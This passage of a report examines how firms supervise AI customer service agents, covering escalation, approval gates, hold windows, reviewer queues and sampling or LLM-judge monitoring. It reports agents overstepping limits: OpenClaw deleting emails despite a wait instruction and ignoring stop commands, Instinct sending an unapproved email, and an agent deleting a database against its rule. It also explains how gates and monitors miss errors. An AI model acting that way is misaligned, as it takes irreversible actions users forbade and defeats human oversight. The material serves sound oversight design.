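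Two other results are also hard to explain by delay alone. Workers who stepped in without an alert did so early, after the agent had handled between three and four rounds, yet ratings for those chats fell by 0.524 points. Technical escalations happened at about the same stage, but ratings for them barely fell. Lu and her co-authors read some of the chats in which workers had stepped in and found both technical and emotional problems, so the workers may have been choosing chats in which the customer was already unhappy. A customer's annoyance may matter more than the number of messages exchanged with the agent.

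Late handover also doesn't easily explain the chats without escalation, which had no handover but whose ratings fell almost as much as those of the emotional escalations. Some of these customers may have needed a person and never got one, but probably not many had unsolved problems, because as a group they came back no more often than customers who had talked to a person. The researchers think customers disliked the way the agent communicated.

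Another possibility is that these customers had already dealt with a chatbot. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which covers an earlier experiment on Taobao, describes a service in which a chatbot answers first and customers can move on to a person if it does not solve their problem. If the same process applied in August 2024, the supervised agent was serving people whom a chatbot had already failed to help and who probably expected a human. A firm that uses its agent as the first point of contact might see a smaller drop in ratings.

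Evidence from debt collection is firmer that a person may not fully repair a bad start. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers. From the sixth day, people called everyone. By day 5, the AI callers had collected less, and the gap was 12% of the overdue amount. It shrank to 2% by day 10 and 0.8% by day 30, then barely changed over the next 11 months. Borrowers first called by the AI were also more likely to miss later payments. By contrast, when an inexperienced person made the first call, the effect mostly disappeared within a few days.

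The order of AI and human calls was random, so differences in borrowers' patience cannot explain the gap. However, these were separate phone calls over several days, made by an older AI system, and borrowers have reasons to avoid paying that Taobao's customers did not have. The experiment shows that some damage can remain after a human takes over. Because everyone switched to human callers on the same day, it doesn't show how much an earlier takeover would have helped.

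Taobao could measure that directly by setting the emotion monitor to raise an alert at the first sign of annoyance in a random half of its eligible chats and leaving it unchanged in the rest. The researchers would need to compare *all* the chats in each half, including those that never triggered an alert, because comparing only the handovers would bring back the problem that Montgomery and colleagues describe. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to treat late handovers as a warning sign and a likely cause of some harm, but not to use the 0.928 points as an estimate of the loss an earlier alert would prevent.

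### Dedicated supervisors or mixed roles

Taobao's supervisors watched the agent while also serving other customers. A worker with two other chats open may not notice that the agent's customer is becoming annoyed. Lu and her co-authors suggest that dedicated supervisors might notice sooner and respond more willingly, but would spend their days with customers the agent had frustrated. They might also lose touch with ordinary customer problems, which they would need to understand to recognise a bad answer.

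The 302 supervisors together received about 57 emotional escalations a day. At the average of 34 seconds of active work per round, each escalation took a supervisor just under three minutes, so all 57 took less than three hours of work. One person could do that much work in a day, but escalations arrive at all hours and sometimes together, so Taobao would need a dedicated team of several people to keep waits short.

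But a team that only answered alerts would still take over from the agent late. To step in earlier, it would have to follow all of the roughly 680 chats the agent handled each day, which would take about 11 hours at a minute per chat. Much of that reading would be uneventful, and the doctors' failure to spot errors in drafts is a reason to doubt that people would stay alert through it.

Moving supervision to a separate team could also remove the benefit to ineligible chats. Taobao's workers had the same number of chats open whether or not they supervised the agent, so each chat the agent handled gave them a little spare time. If other people supervised those chats, each worker would probably get another customer to serve herself. The same could happen with mixed roles if a manager decided that supervising chats took no effort and gave everyone more work. A firm that wants the higher ratings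 on ineligible chats has to leave workers some of the time that the agent frees.

*Learning When to Automate* (2026) models how much a firm relies on automation and how it divides a limited number of workers among queues as a single decision, made while the firm is still learning how well the software and the workers perform. At Taobao, a more sensitive emotion monitor would have sent workers more chats, leaving them less time for other customers. A firm should therefore judge a new alert setting by the results for all its customers, including those who never talk to the agent.

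How workers use an AI system may matter, as well as how a firm divides their time. In *Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance*, Lin, Lan and Fu (2025) reported on a randomised field experiment on a large e-commerce platform. They found that informed reliance produced better service than reactive oversight, especially for complex questions and before a sale. Language models graded the service, so we can't tell from this result whether customers were happier.

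Mixed roles seem better for a firm with few eligible chats, provided that the monitor raises emotional alerts early. A small dedicated team becomes more attractive as the agent's share of the work grows, because there are more difficult chats to keep the team busy and more customers to lose without supervision. Rotating workers through the team for a few hours at a time might reduce the strain, though the experiment did not test this.

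### What a 2024 system can show about current agents

Taobao's agent followed fixed procedures for a small set of routine problems, and workers still had to take over 65% of its chats. Current models can do much more, so it would be a mistake to use Taobao's 65% to decide how many supervisors a firm needs now. In the *τ-Voice* test, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 simulated customer service tasks in text.

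But success on simulated tasks may not carry over to a firm with complicated policies. In March 2026, Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, released a harder test in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try. Even when Sierra supplied the right documents, the best result was about 40%. Newer models have probably improved on this.

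A more capable agent can still be unpredictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their measures included whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether its stated confidence predicts success. An agent that could tell when it was likely to fail could hand over the chat before the customer became frustrated, so the firm would depend less on a monitor that detects signs of anger.

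The findings about workers may hold true longer than those about the agent, since people still have limited attention and still find angry customers hard to help. But the experiment tested very light supervision, with workers supervising two or three agent chats a day among 45, so the results may not apply to someone who watches 20 agents at once. Supervision benefited the worker's other chats in the experiment, but alerts that kept interrupting the worker could easily make those chats worse.

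Better agents may also leave supervisors with harder work. During Choi and colleagues' study, the lender upgraded its AI callers, and one improvement raised the amount they collected in the first five days by three percentage points. The human callers who took over on day 6 then collected three points less, because the most easily persuaded borrowers had already paid. If the same happens in customer service, an improved agent will hand over fewer chats, but a larger share of them will involve a difficult problem or an angry customer. A firm that cuts supervisors in proportion to the drop in handovers could then have too few.

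## Approval gates for high-impact actions

Taobao's workers could step in only after the agent had begun writing to a customer. An approval gate applies before the customer sees anything. But a firm may believe it has a gate when it has only told the agent to ask for approval first. In 2026, two people reported that their AI assistants had acted without their approval.

### OpenClaw and Instinct

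In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without asking. Yue told it several times to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down its processes.

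Yue blames the size of her inbox. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long task reaches that limit, the software around the model replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. Yue wrote that compaction had removed her instruction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that test probably never triggered compaction, so it could not have revealed the problem.

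Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and might have missed one. The agent later told her that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but this is weak evidence against compaction because she had just restated the rule in her question.

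Less is known about Instinct, a personal assistant in private testing. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Instinct sent an email for one user without prior consent. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) identifies the user as Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor, who called the email "innocuous". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* refers to "emails", but a single email is better supported. Neither SC Media nor the OECD says whether Instinct had been told to ask first.

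Neither incident harmed a customer, but a firm could easily give its support agent the same kind of instruction that Yue gave hers.

### Instructions and gates

When an agent sends an email, the language model only writes a request that names the email tool, the recipient and the text. Ordinary software then reads the request and sends the email. An instruction such as "ask before sending" makes the model less likely to write the request, but doesn't change how the software handles it. A gate in the sending software holds the request for approval whether or not the model follows the instruction.

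An agent can break an instruction it still has. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a database at PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds. Afterwards it quoted its rule, which began with "NEVER" and banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule may not have covered a database. Either way, stronger wording is a poor remedy. OpenClaw responded to Yue's complaint by writing her approval rule into a file called MEMORY.md. The rule might survive compaction there, but it is still only text, which the model can disregard.

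*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a real approval gate for agents that manage computer servers. Every request goes through a gateway, a program between the agent and the systems it acts on. If a request needs approval, the gateway suspends it and shows a reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact contents and a preview of the effect. The approval covers only that request. The gateway enforces this with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the request that changes if the request does. Approval of a reply that offers customers 30 days would therefore not release one that offers 60. Approvals also expire, so the agent cannot use an old one.

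The firm also has to prevent agents from bypassing the gate. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific computing that always need the user's approval to write outside the project's folders, because they might otherwise change their own permissions. An email agent should likewise have no password for the mail server and no browser logged in to the firm's webmail.

A stop button needs the same protection. Yue's messages from her phone were further instructions to the agent. If she had been able to block its access to the mailbox, she could have stopped it whether or not it followed them.

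### Choosing what to hold

Human approval is only one way to restrict an agent. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven of 35 developers said they limited their agents' autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise actions. One of them let users change the agent's customer support plans. Another developer replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps, which leaves less to approve but limits the requests the agent can handle.

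*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting permissions for each class of action instead of choosing one level of autonomy for the whole agent. This makes sense for customer service, where the same agent may both confirm opening hours and cancel an insurance policy.

A firm can start with the damage a wrong message might do. At the earlier estimate of about $33 per error caught, review pays for itself if the average wrong message does more damage than that. A wrong announcement to 10,000 customers does more than $33 of damage if it does just over a third of a cent to each. Such an announcement should nearly always go through a gate, and the reviewer should see some finished emails as well as the template.

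The software can compare the amount of a refund or credit with a limit. The limit should apply to totals as well as single payments. If an agent can refund up to $100 without approval, 50 mistaken refunds of $90 would cost $4,500 and never reach a reviewer.

Reversibility is harder to judge, because a second email can correct the first but the firm may still have to honour what the first one promised, as Air Canada did. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, therefore requires explicit confirmation for actions that carry a real-world commitment as well as for irreversible ones. A message that changes a customer's terms carries such a commitment even if the firm can change them back.

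Legal and medical advice should have an approval gate because customers may act on it in ways that a later correction can't undo, and because some laws require approval in advance. The reviewer must know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake, since having a general support worker approve a medical reply would delay it and might not make the customer any safer.

A message with acceptable text can still do harm if it goes to the wrong person. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a set of tests for business agents, includes a task in which the agent sends a customer a copy of an order notification. In one version, the agent sends it to the verified contact on the order, and in the other it sends the same notification to a different contact, which discloses the customer's data. A reviewer who reads only the text would approve both messages, but a simple program could check every recipient against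 the order record.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a program that decides whether an agent should carry out an action, ask a person or refuse. Its criteria for asking include:

- several customers or records match the request;
- the amount, recipient or date is missing;
- a bulk action affects a protected group, such as people whose records the firm must keep for a lawsuit;
- a small request has turned into a much larger action.

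These criteria could catch errors that a topic-based rule would miss. For example, if a firm has three customers called Anna, an agent asked to "tell Anna her refund is ready" could message the wrong one, even though the request looks harmless.

The software still has to recognise which messages meet the criteria. A refund is easy to recognise because it has its own tool and a numerical amount, but a promise about refunds goes out through the same email tool as a thank-you note. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, gives this decision to a language model and tells it to require approval when unsure. That helps, but the gate won't hold a message that the model confidently misclassifies as low-risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests a safer default, which is to block a list of forbidden actions, allow a list of low-risk ones, and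 send everything else to a person. Unusual messages would then wait for review, although reviewers would probably get many unnecessary requests in the first weeks.

### Hold windows

Published schemes differ in what happens if nobody answers an approval request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a middle tier, "Notify", in which the software tells a person about an action and goes ahead unless someone cancels it within a short window, for example 30 seconds. The guide still calls for explicit confirmation for emails to outside recipients, and Magentic-UI requires approval for emails, form submissions and purchases. Under those rules, an email is not sent if nobody responds.

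Cancelling an email works only if the software has a *hold window*, the short delay before sending mentioned in the opening section. *L3M* (2026), a system that can undo an agent's changes to its own files, distinguishes restoring the agent's state from reversing an effect already visible to the outside world. Once an email has been sent, the software can at most send an apology.

A hold window of 30 seconds is too short for the reviewer in the earlier examples, who needs a minute to read a message. It may be enough for an employee who requested the email to notice a wrong name at the top. If an agent runs unattended, the window helps mainly when a monitor finds a fault quickly and staff can cancel all the messages still waiting.

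Suppose that the agent writes *r* wrong messages an hour, that the firm stops it *D* hours after the first one, and that each message waits *H* hours. When the firm stops the agent, it also cancels the messages in the window. If D is longer than H, exposure is:

exposure = *r* × (*D* − *H*)

A delay before sending keeps all wrong messages from customers if the firm finds and stops the fault before the delay ends. Suppose an agent writes ten wrong messages an hour and the system holds each one for 10 minutes. If the firm finds and stops the fault within eight minutes, no customer receives a wrong message. If that takes three hours, about 28 of the 30 wrong messages still go out.

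This assumes that the monitor reads messages while they are being held. If the firm relies on customer complaints instead, the first complaint also arrives ten minutes later, so D grows by the same amount as H and the window has no benefit.

The window delays every message, including the correct ones. A ten-minute delay would hardly matter for a monthly statement but would ruin a live chat, so a firm should set the window separately for each type of message.

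### A gate that lets the third attempt through

A program can check far more messages than a person can. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests JevAct, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the firm's written policy into yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that checks dates and amounts. An airline's policy, for example, allows a customer to cancel a booking if she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, she has a business-class ticket, or her insurance covers the reason.

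1. *Propose.* The agent writes a request to cancel the booking.
2. *Trigger.* The software checks the request because it would change a record. It also checks handovers, in which the agent transfers the customer to a person or tells her that nothing more can be done.
3. *Check.* The code looks up facts such as the booking date. A separate model, Kev, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. Kev gives a probability for each answer, and the system counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
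4. *Commit or revise.* If the request passes, the software carries it out. Otherwise it discards the request, tells the agent what was wrong and lets it try again.

The agent can revise a proposed change to a record at most twice and a proposed handover once. After that, its next proposal goes through without a check. If the system rejects a cancellation twice, it tells the agent to reply to the customer instead. But the agent can still submit the cancellation a third time, and the software would then carry it out.

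*Think Before You Act* compares agents with and without JevAct on simulated customer service tasks, with three runs of each. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs, for a selection of the models:

| Test | Agent's model | Without JevAct | With JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, 114 tasks | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 80.7% |
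| Telecom | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 82.5% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Airline | gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% | 44.0% |

All eight models improved on the telecom tasks, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On the airline tasks, four of six models improved and two got slightly worse. In a third test, which measured general use of software tools and had no written policy, all nine models improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

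The airline results are more relevant to a firm worried about unauthorised changes. On the telecom tasks, agents mostly failed by giving up too early, and the handover check reminded them of steps they had not tried. That is useful, but it is a different problem from stopping a wrong refund. The telecom gain also disappeared when a different language model played the customer, with a fall of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

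Some of the benefit may come simply from a second attempt. When gpt-oss-120b was the agent, sending back every change once, without checking it, helped as much as the full system did. But in one set of airline runs with GPT-4.1, doing this left the success rate at 50%, while the code checks alone raised it to 68% and the full system raised it to 72%.

Kev also missed most of the bad actions in a separate test on 260 recorded airline requests. It flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and only two of the 159 correct ones. Its 32% detection rate is close to the 25% to 35% of errors that doctors caught in AI-drafted messages, though the tasks are too different for much of a comparison. Because false alarms were rare, staff or agents would have little reason to ignore the flags. But even a judge that answered every compiled question perfectly would have missed 42 of the incorrect requests, because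 the questions covered the policy and not exactly what the customer had asked for.

The checks are cheap. Checking with Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per airline task when GPT-4.1 was the agent, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 was also the judge. At 50 cents a minute, a human reviewer's first minute costs about 300 times as much as Kev. The Kev estimate assumes the firm keeps its rented processors fully in use, and it leaves out the agent's extra work. With JevAct, GPT-4.1 read about 3% more text per airline task and 28% more per telecom task. *Think Before You Act* leaves the total delay for customers to future work.

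JevAct would have missed all three false replies in the chatbot cases, because it checks only handovers and changes to records. An ordinary answer about refunds, devices or prices goes straight to the customer. A firm could extend the check to replies that state terms, but the published results don't show how well that would work.

### A gate that stays shut

Letting the third attempt through makes sense in a benchmark, where a false alarm would otherwise leave the agent stuck and the task would fail. In a firm, someone else can take over the task. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* blocks the request until a person approves it, and refuses deletions on live systems even with approval. If the agent keeps making requests that the policy refuses, the software stops the process and passes the problem to a person.

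A firm could combine the two designs by giving the agent two chances to revise a message and holding it for a person if it still fails the checks. If the trigger selects 20 messages an hour and the checks still reject 10% of them after two revisions, a person would read only two an hour. The other 18 would have passed checks that miss many errors, so the riskiest types of message should go to a person even when they pass.

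The email agent described in the opening section, from *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, always waits for a person after drafting an email. The example is illustrative, and nobody has measured how well it works, but it raises three practical questions.

A language model determines whether the condition for approval, "after email is generated", has been met. In the published log, it correctly detects that a draft exists. Ordinary code could check this just as well, without the risk of a model error.

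The approver is whoever started the task. This works when an employee asks the agent to write an invitation, but when a customer's email starts the task, the approver would be the customer, so the firm must name someone else.

The person should also have to approve the second draft, because the agent might correct the event date and change something else.

### Ten minutes or half an hour

Every message at a human gate waits for the reviewer. The standard model of a single queue gives a rough estimate of how long. Like the queueing formula in the opening section, it assumes random arrivals and variable review times, but here there is only one reviewer. If the reviewer can handle *m* messages an hour and *a* arrive, the average time in hours from arrival to decision is:

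average time = 1 / (*m* − *a*)

For a reviewer who handles 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, this gives:

| Messages arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 8% | 2.2 minutes | Almost none |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Increasing the load from 24 to 28 messages an hour triples the average time a message takes to get through review. The reviewer needs spare time to catch up after several messages arrive together, and at 30 an hour there is none left. A manager who sees that a reviewer is busy 80% of the time might mistake the rest for room for more work.

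These are long-run averages. With 28 arrivals an hour, the queue takes more than a working day to build up to its average, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue will do better than the table shows. But if 24 messages an hour keep arriving during 16 hours overnight without a reviewer, 384 are waiting in the morning. The reviewer clears only six more an hour than arrive, or 48 in an eight-hour day, and never catches up. An agent that works at night needs either a reviewer at night or far fewer held messages.

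If only one message in ten needed review, the gate would hold 2.4 of the 24 messages an agent writes each hour. Each held message would be delayed about 2.2 minutes, nearly all of it reading time, and the rest would go out immediately. The same reviewer could instead cover an agent that writes 240 messages an hour, with held messages delayed ten minutes on average.

If the gate holds only a tenth of messages, some errors will be in the rest, so the result depends on which tenth the firm holds. If an agent writes 24 messages an hour and 5% are wrong, it writes 1.2 wrong messages an hour. A reviewer who reads everything and catches 30% of the errors stops 0.36 of them. If the held tenth contains 60% of the wrong messages, a reviewer who reads only that tenth and still catches 30% stops 0.22 an hour. But if having fewer messages to read raises the share caught to 50%, the reviewer stops 0.36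 an hour while reading a tenth as many messages. This improvement is plausible because 30% of the messages the reviewer reads would be wrong instead of 5%, but a firm would have to measure it.

### Approval by habit

People who receive constant approval requests may start to accept them without reading. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls this "approval fatigue". Agent designers commonly worry about it, but good measurements of how often it happens are hard to find, and the rate surely depends on the work.

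The queue also puts pressure on reviewers to work faster. If 28 messages arrive each hour, a reviewer who spends one minute on each instead of two can cut the average time from arrival to decision from 30 minutes to about two. A manager who watches only that average can't tell whether the reviewer has become more skilled or has stopped opening the customer's order before she clicks "approve". The firm can find out by planting known errors in the queue or by having a second person review some of the approved messages.

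A better approval request can make careful review quicker. *When Agents Act Unwatched* advises designers to show the exact effect of an action and the remaining alternatives, because a vague confirmation leaves the user to check without evidence. "Send this reply?" is vague. For the headphones customer, a useful request would show that the reply promises 60 days and the current policy allows 30. The software would need the current policy to show this, and with that policy it could probably have stopped the reply without a reviewer.

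*When Agents Act Unwatched* also suggests that software can batch low-risk actions. A reviewer might approve 40 delivery notices at once after reading a few. This saves clicking, but the firm should count the batch as sampled, because nobody has read the rest.

Many products also reduce requests by offering an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that each click expands what the agent can do without asking. A tired reviewer could exempt refund replies after approving 20 good ones, and the agent could keep sending them without approval long afterward. PegasusAI Studio limits this by asking before an agent submits a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. But it also has an "autopilot" setting that lets the agent act without confirmation. A firm could make exemptions for customer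 messages expire after a week and let only managers grant them for messages about money, terms, and legal or medical advice.

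## Scoring and sampling messages in deployed agents

Reviewers at an approval gate have time to read only a limited number of messages, so a busy agent sends most of its messages without approval. The firm then has to look for errors in messages that customers have already received. It can have people read some of them, use software to score all of them, or combine the two.

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build AI agents and collected survey responses about 86 systems in full or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about how they check outputs, 74% relied on people, 52% used an LLM judge, and 39% used both. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%. That figure also includes checks before launch, so it doesn't show how many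 agents have their live messages read by a person. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates.

Sixty-six percent of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a judge to score each output and sometimes for a person to read it. But only 40% of the agents mainly served outside customers, and many did background work that would take a person hours. Five of the 20 interviewed teams needed responses in real time. A firm usually has a few minutes to check an email reply to a customer before sending it, but it has much less time in live chat, so more of the checking has to happen after the reply is sent.

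### A judge, experts and a random share

Two of the interviewed teams use the same design. One team's agent automates work on insurance claims, and the other's helps cloud engineers and business staff. Neither is a customer service agent, but the design would suit one:

1. An LLM judge gives each response a confidence score.
2. Experts review the responses with low scores.
3. People also review a random share of the responses with high scores.

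The random share is necessary because a judge can give a wrong answer a high score. If the judge checks the headphones reply against the same outdated returns page that the agent used, the reply could score near the top, so sending experts more low-scoring responses might not catch the error. Random selection ignores the score, so it is the only part of the design that can find errors in replies the judge scores highly. The reviewer must then check the reply against the current policy, not the page the agent used.

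The random share also measures how many errors the judge misses. Suppose the judge gives high scores to 180 of an agent's 200 hourly messages, and reviewers read 5% of those, or about 1,500 a week. If they find 15 wrong messages, the error rate among high-scoring messages appears to be 1%. If reviewers recognise only 35% of the errors they read, the rate is closer to 3%, or about five wrong messages an hour. Without the random share, the firm would know only about errors in low-scoring messages, and if there were few of those, it might wrongly conclude that the agent was performing well.

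The alternative to scoring and sampling messages is to wait for consequences. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents used in insurance otherwise get feedback only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

### How long sampling takes

Let *s* be the share of messages the firm samples and *r* the reviewer's sensitivity. The firm catches a wrong message only if the message is in the sample and the reviewer recognises the error, which has a probability of *s* × *r*. If this chance is the same and independent for every wrong message, the average number of wrong messages up to and including the first catch is:

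average number = 1 / (*s* × *r*)

An unlucky firm will wait much longer than the average. The chance of catching nothing in *n* wrong messages is (1 − *s* × *r*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of at least one catch, the firm needs this to fall to 5%, so:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *s* × *r*), rounded up

The table applies both formulas to a 2% sample and an agent that sends 10 wrong messages an hour. The two lower sensitivities are the ends of the range for doctors who reviewed AI drafts.

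| Reviewer sensitivity | Average to first catch | Time | For a 95% chance of a catch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 messages | 5 hours | 149 messages | 15 hours |
| 35% | 143 messages | 14 hours | 427 messages | 43 hours |
| 25% | 200 messages | 20 hours | 598 messages | 60 hours |

These times assume that someone reads each sampled message immediately. If the agent works around the clock and a reviewer reads the sample once a day, a message waits 12 hours on average. With *w* wrong messages an hour and an average wait of *L* hours:

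exposure at first catch = 1 / (*s* × *r*) + *w* × *L*

At 35% sensitivity, the total is 143 + 120, or 263 wrong messages in about 26 hours. Reading the sample every 12 hours would cut the average wait to six hours and prevent 60 wrong messages, with no extra reading. To prevent as many by sampling more, the firm would have to raise its sampling rate from 2% to about 3.4% and read 70% more messages.

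A 2% sample of 200 messages an hour is 96 messages a day, which takes about an hour and a half to review at a minute each. A minute may be too short when the reviewer has to follow a whole conversation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), human reviewers took 24 to 36 minutes to assess each retail or telecom conversation with a voice agent. At that pace, 96 conversations would take 38 to 58 hours. Those reviewers compared each conversation with an ideal version and traced every speech-recognition error. Someone who only checks whether the answers are true should be much faster, though they may still need to open the customer's order and look up a policy.

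The formula also assumes that the 10 wrong messages an hour have the same cause. If they come from ten separate faults, each producing one an hour, the average time to catch any particular fault is 143 hours, or about six days.

The assumption of independence is more worrying. A reviewer who doesn't know that the returns policy has changed will pass the headphones reply every time she sees it. In the extreme case, reviewers would have a measured sensitivity of 35% because they always recognise 35% of faults and never recognise the other 65%, however many messages they read. Using several reviewers helps only if they know different things or have the current policy in front of them.

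Finally, staff need to look for a pattern as soon as they catch one wrong reply. If they correct it and wait for a second example, the average number of wrong messages before they investigate rises from 143 to 286.

### Reading more where errors are likely

A firm can find many faults sooner, without reading more, by sampling some messages more heavily. Good candidates are messages that could do serious damage, messages based on a new template, and messages sent soon after a change of model. New templates and models are included because nobody has yet seen how they perform with real customers.

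Suppose 20 of the 200 hourly messages use a new template, and the firm thinks the next fault has an 80% chance of being in that template. A reviewer with 35% sensitivity reads an average of four messages an hour. The table shows the average number of wrong messages that go out, up to and including the first one the reviewer catches.

| Read per hour: new template / others | Fault in new template | Fault elsewhere | Average, given the 80% chance |
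|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 3.6 (2% of each) | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| 1.6 / 2.4 | 36 | 214 | 71 |
| 2 / 2 | 29 | 257 | 74 |
| 4 / 0 | 14 | Never caught | No finite average |

Under these assumptions, reading 1.6 messages from the new template and 2.4 others gives the lowest average, half that of the uniform sample. To find this split, the firm multiplies each group's chance of containing the fault by its number of messages and takes the square root. This gives √(0.8 × 20) = 4 and √(0.2 × 180) = 6, so the firm divides its reading 4 to 6. If wrong messages in one group do more damage, the firm also multiplies by each group's damage per message before taking the square root.

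The 80% is a guess. If the new template is no riskier than anything else, the same split raises the average from 143 wrong messages to 196. The firm should therefore return to a more even sample once the template has worked well for a while. It should also keep reading some messages from every group, because faults can appear where nobody expects them.

The firm can also concentrate its reading on certain periods. Suppose a new model causes errors in 5% of all messages from the moment it starts work. If the reviewer spends half of the day's 96 reads on messages from the model's first two hours, and reads them promptly, she has a 58% chance of catching at least one error from that period. A uniform 2% sample would give her a 13% chance.

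Uneven sampling makes the agent look worse than it is because the reviewer sees more of the messages most likely to be wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, the firm must calculate each group's error rate and weight it by the number of messages in that group.

### False alarms and missed errors

An LLM judge can read every message, so it finds the errors it recognises much faster than sampling does. If the judge flags every message with a given fault, and experts read the flagged messages at once and recognise the fault 35% of the time, they catch it after about three wrong messages on average. If the judge never flags the fault, the same experts reading a 2% random sample catch it after about 143. For a judge that always flags four in five kinds of fault and never flags the rest, the overall average is about 31 wrong messages, and more than 90% of those come from the faults it never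 flags.

Judges also flag correct messages. *PROBE* (2026) reports tests of a judge that decides whether AI agents have broken written policies while using software tools. Human reviewers found violations in 42 of 207 cases, while the judge flagged 159. The judge missed four of these violations, but 121 of its flags were false alarms. For one policy classed as critical, every flag was wrong. Given 200 messages an hour, ten of them wrong, a judge with these error rates would flag about nine of the wrong messages and 139 correct ones. Experts would need almost two and a half hours to read each hour's flags. The tests were not specifically about customer service, and both human reviewers were authors of the paper.

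Better design can reduce false alarms. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a program that looks for invented content in a legal chatbot's replies. The program found 81% of the errors with one language model and 94% with another, and about 55% of its flags were correct with both. Two existing detectors found at least 97% of the errors, but only about 30% of their flags were correct. They often mistook the chatbot's questions, suggestions and common-sense remarks for invented facts. Customer service agents often ask questions and make suggestions, so they could easily set off the same false alarms.

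*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports errors that automated checks missed in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the test conversations. In one batch, people who read every conversation found nine recurring problems, of which the automated checks had caught two. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the automated pass-or-fail check had flagged none of the conversations.

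The judge had described many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order. But the judge could score only three qualities (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the reported failure rate was 0%.

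Some errors are also hard to see in a single reply. In one test, a customer with a full cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a reviewer has to know what is in the cart and what the customer just said. The judge's system again recorded this type of failure under brand voice.

A firm should therefore check what its judge scores. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes agents from Observe.AI that handle more than 6,000 calls a day, and a judge that the company uses for clients' quality checks. The judge's yes/no questions cover qualities such as empathy, clarity and whether the agent recognised and resolved the customer's request. A polite reply with the wrong return deadline could score well on all of these.

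When a firm knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's count. Let *k* be the share of wrong messages that the judge flags, and *f* the share of correct ones:

true share wrong = (share flagged − *f*) / (*k* − *f*)

If a judge flags 12% of messages, with *k* at 80% and *f* at 5%, about 9.3% of messages are wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, fails when a check flags nothing. If *k* and *f* are both zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the true share of wrong messages could be anything. To estimate *k* and *f*, people must review messages the judge passed as well as ones it flagged.

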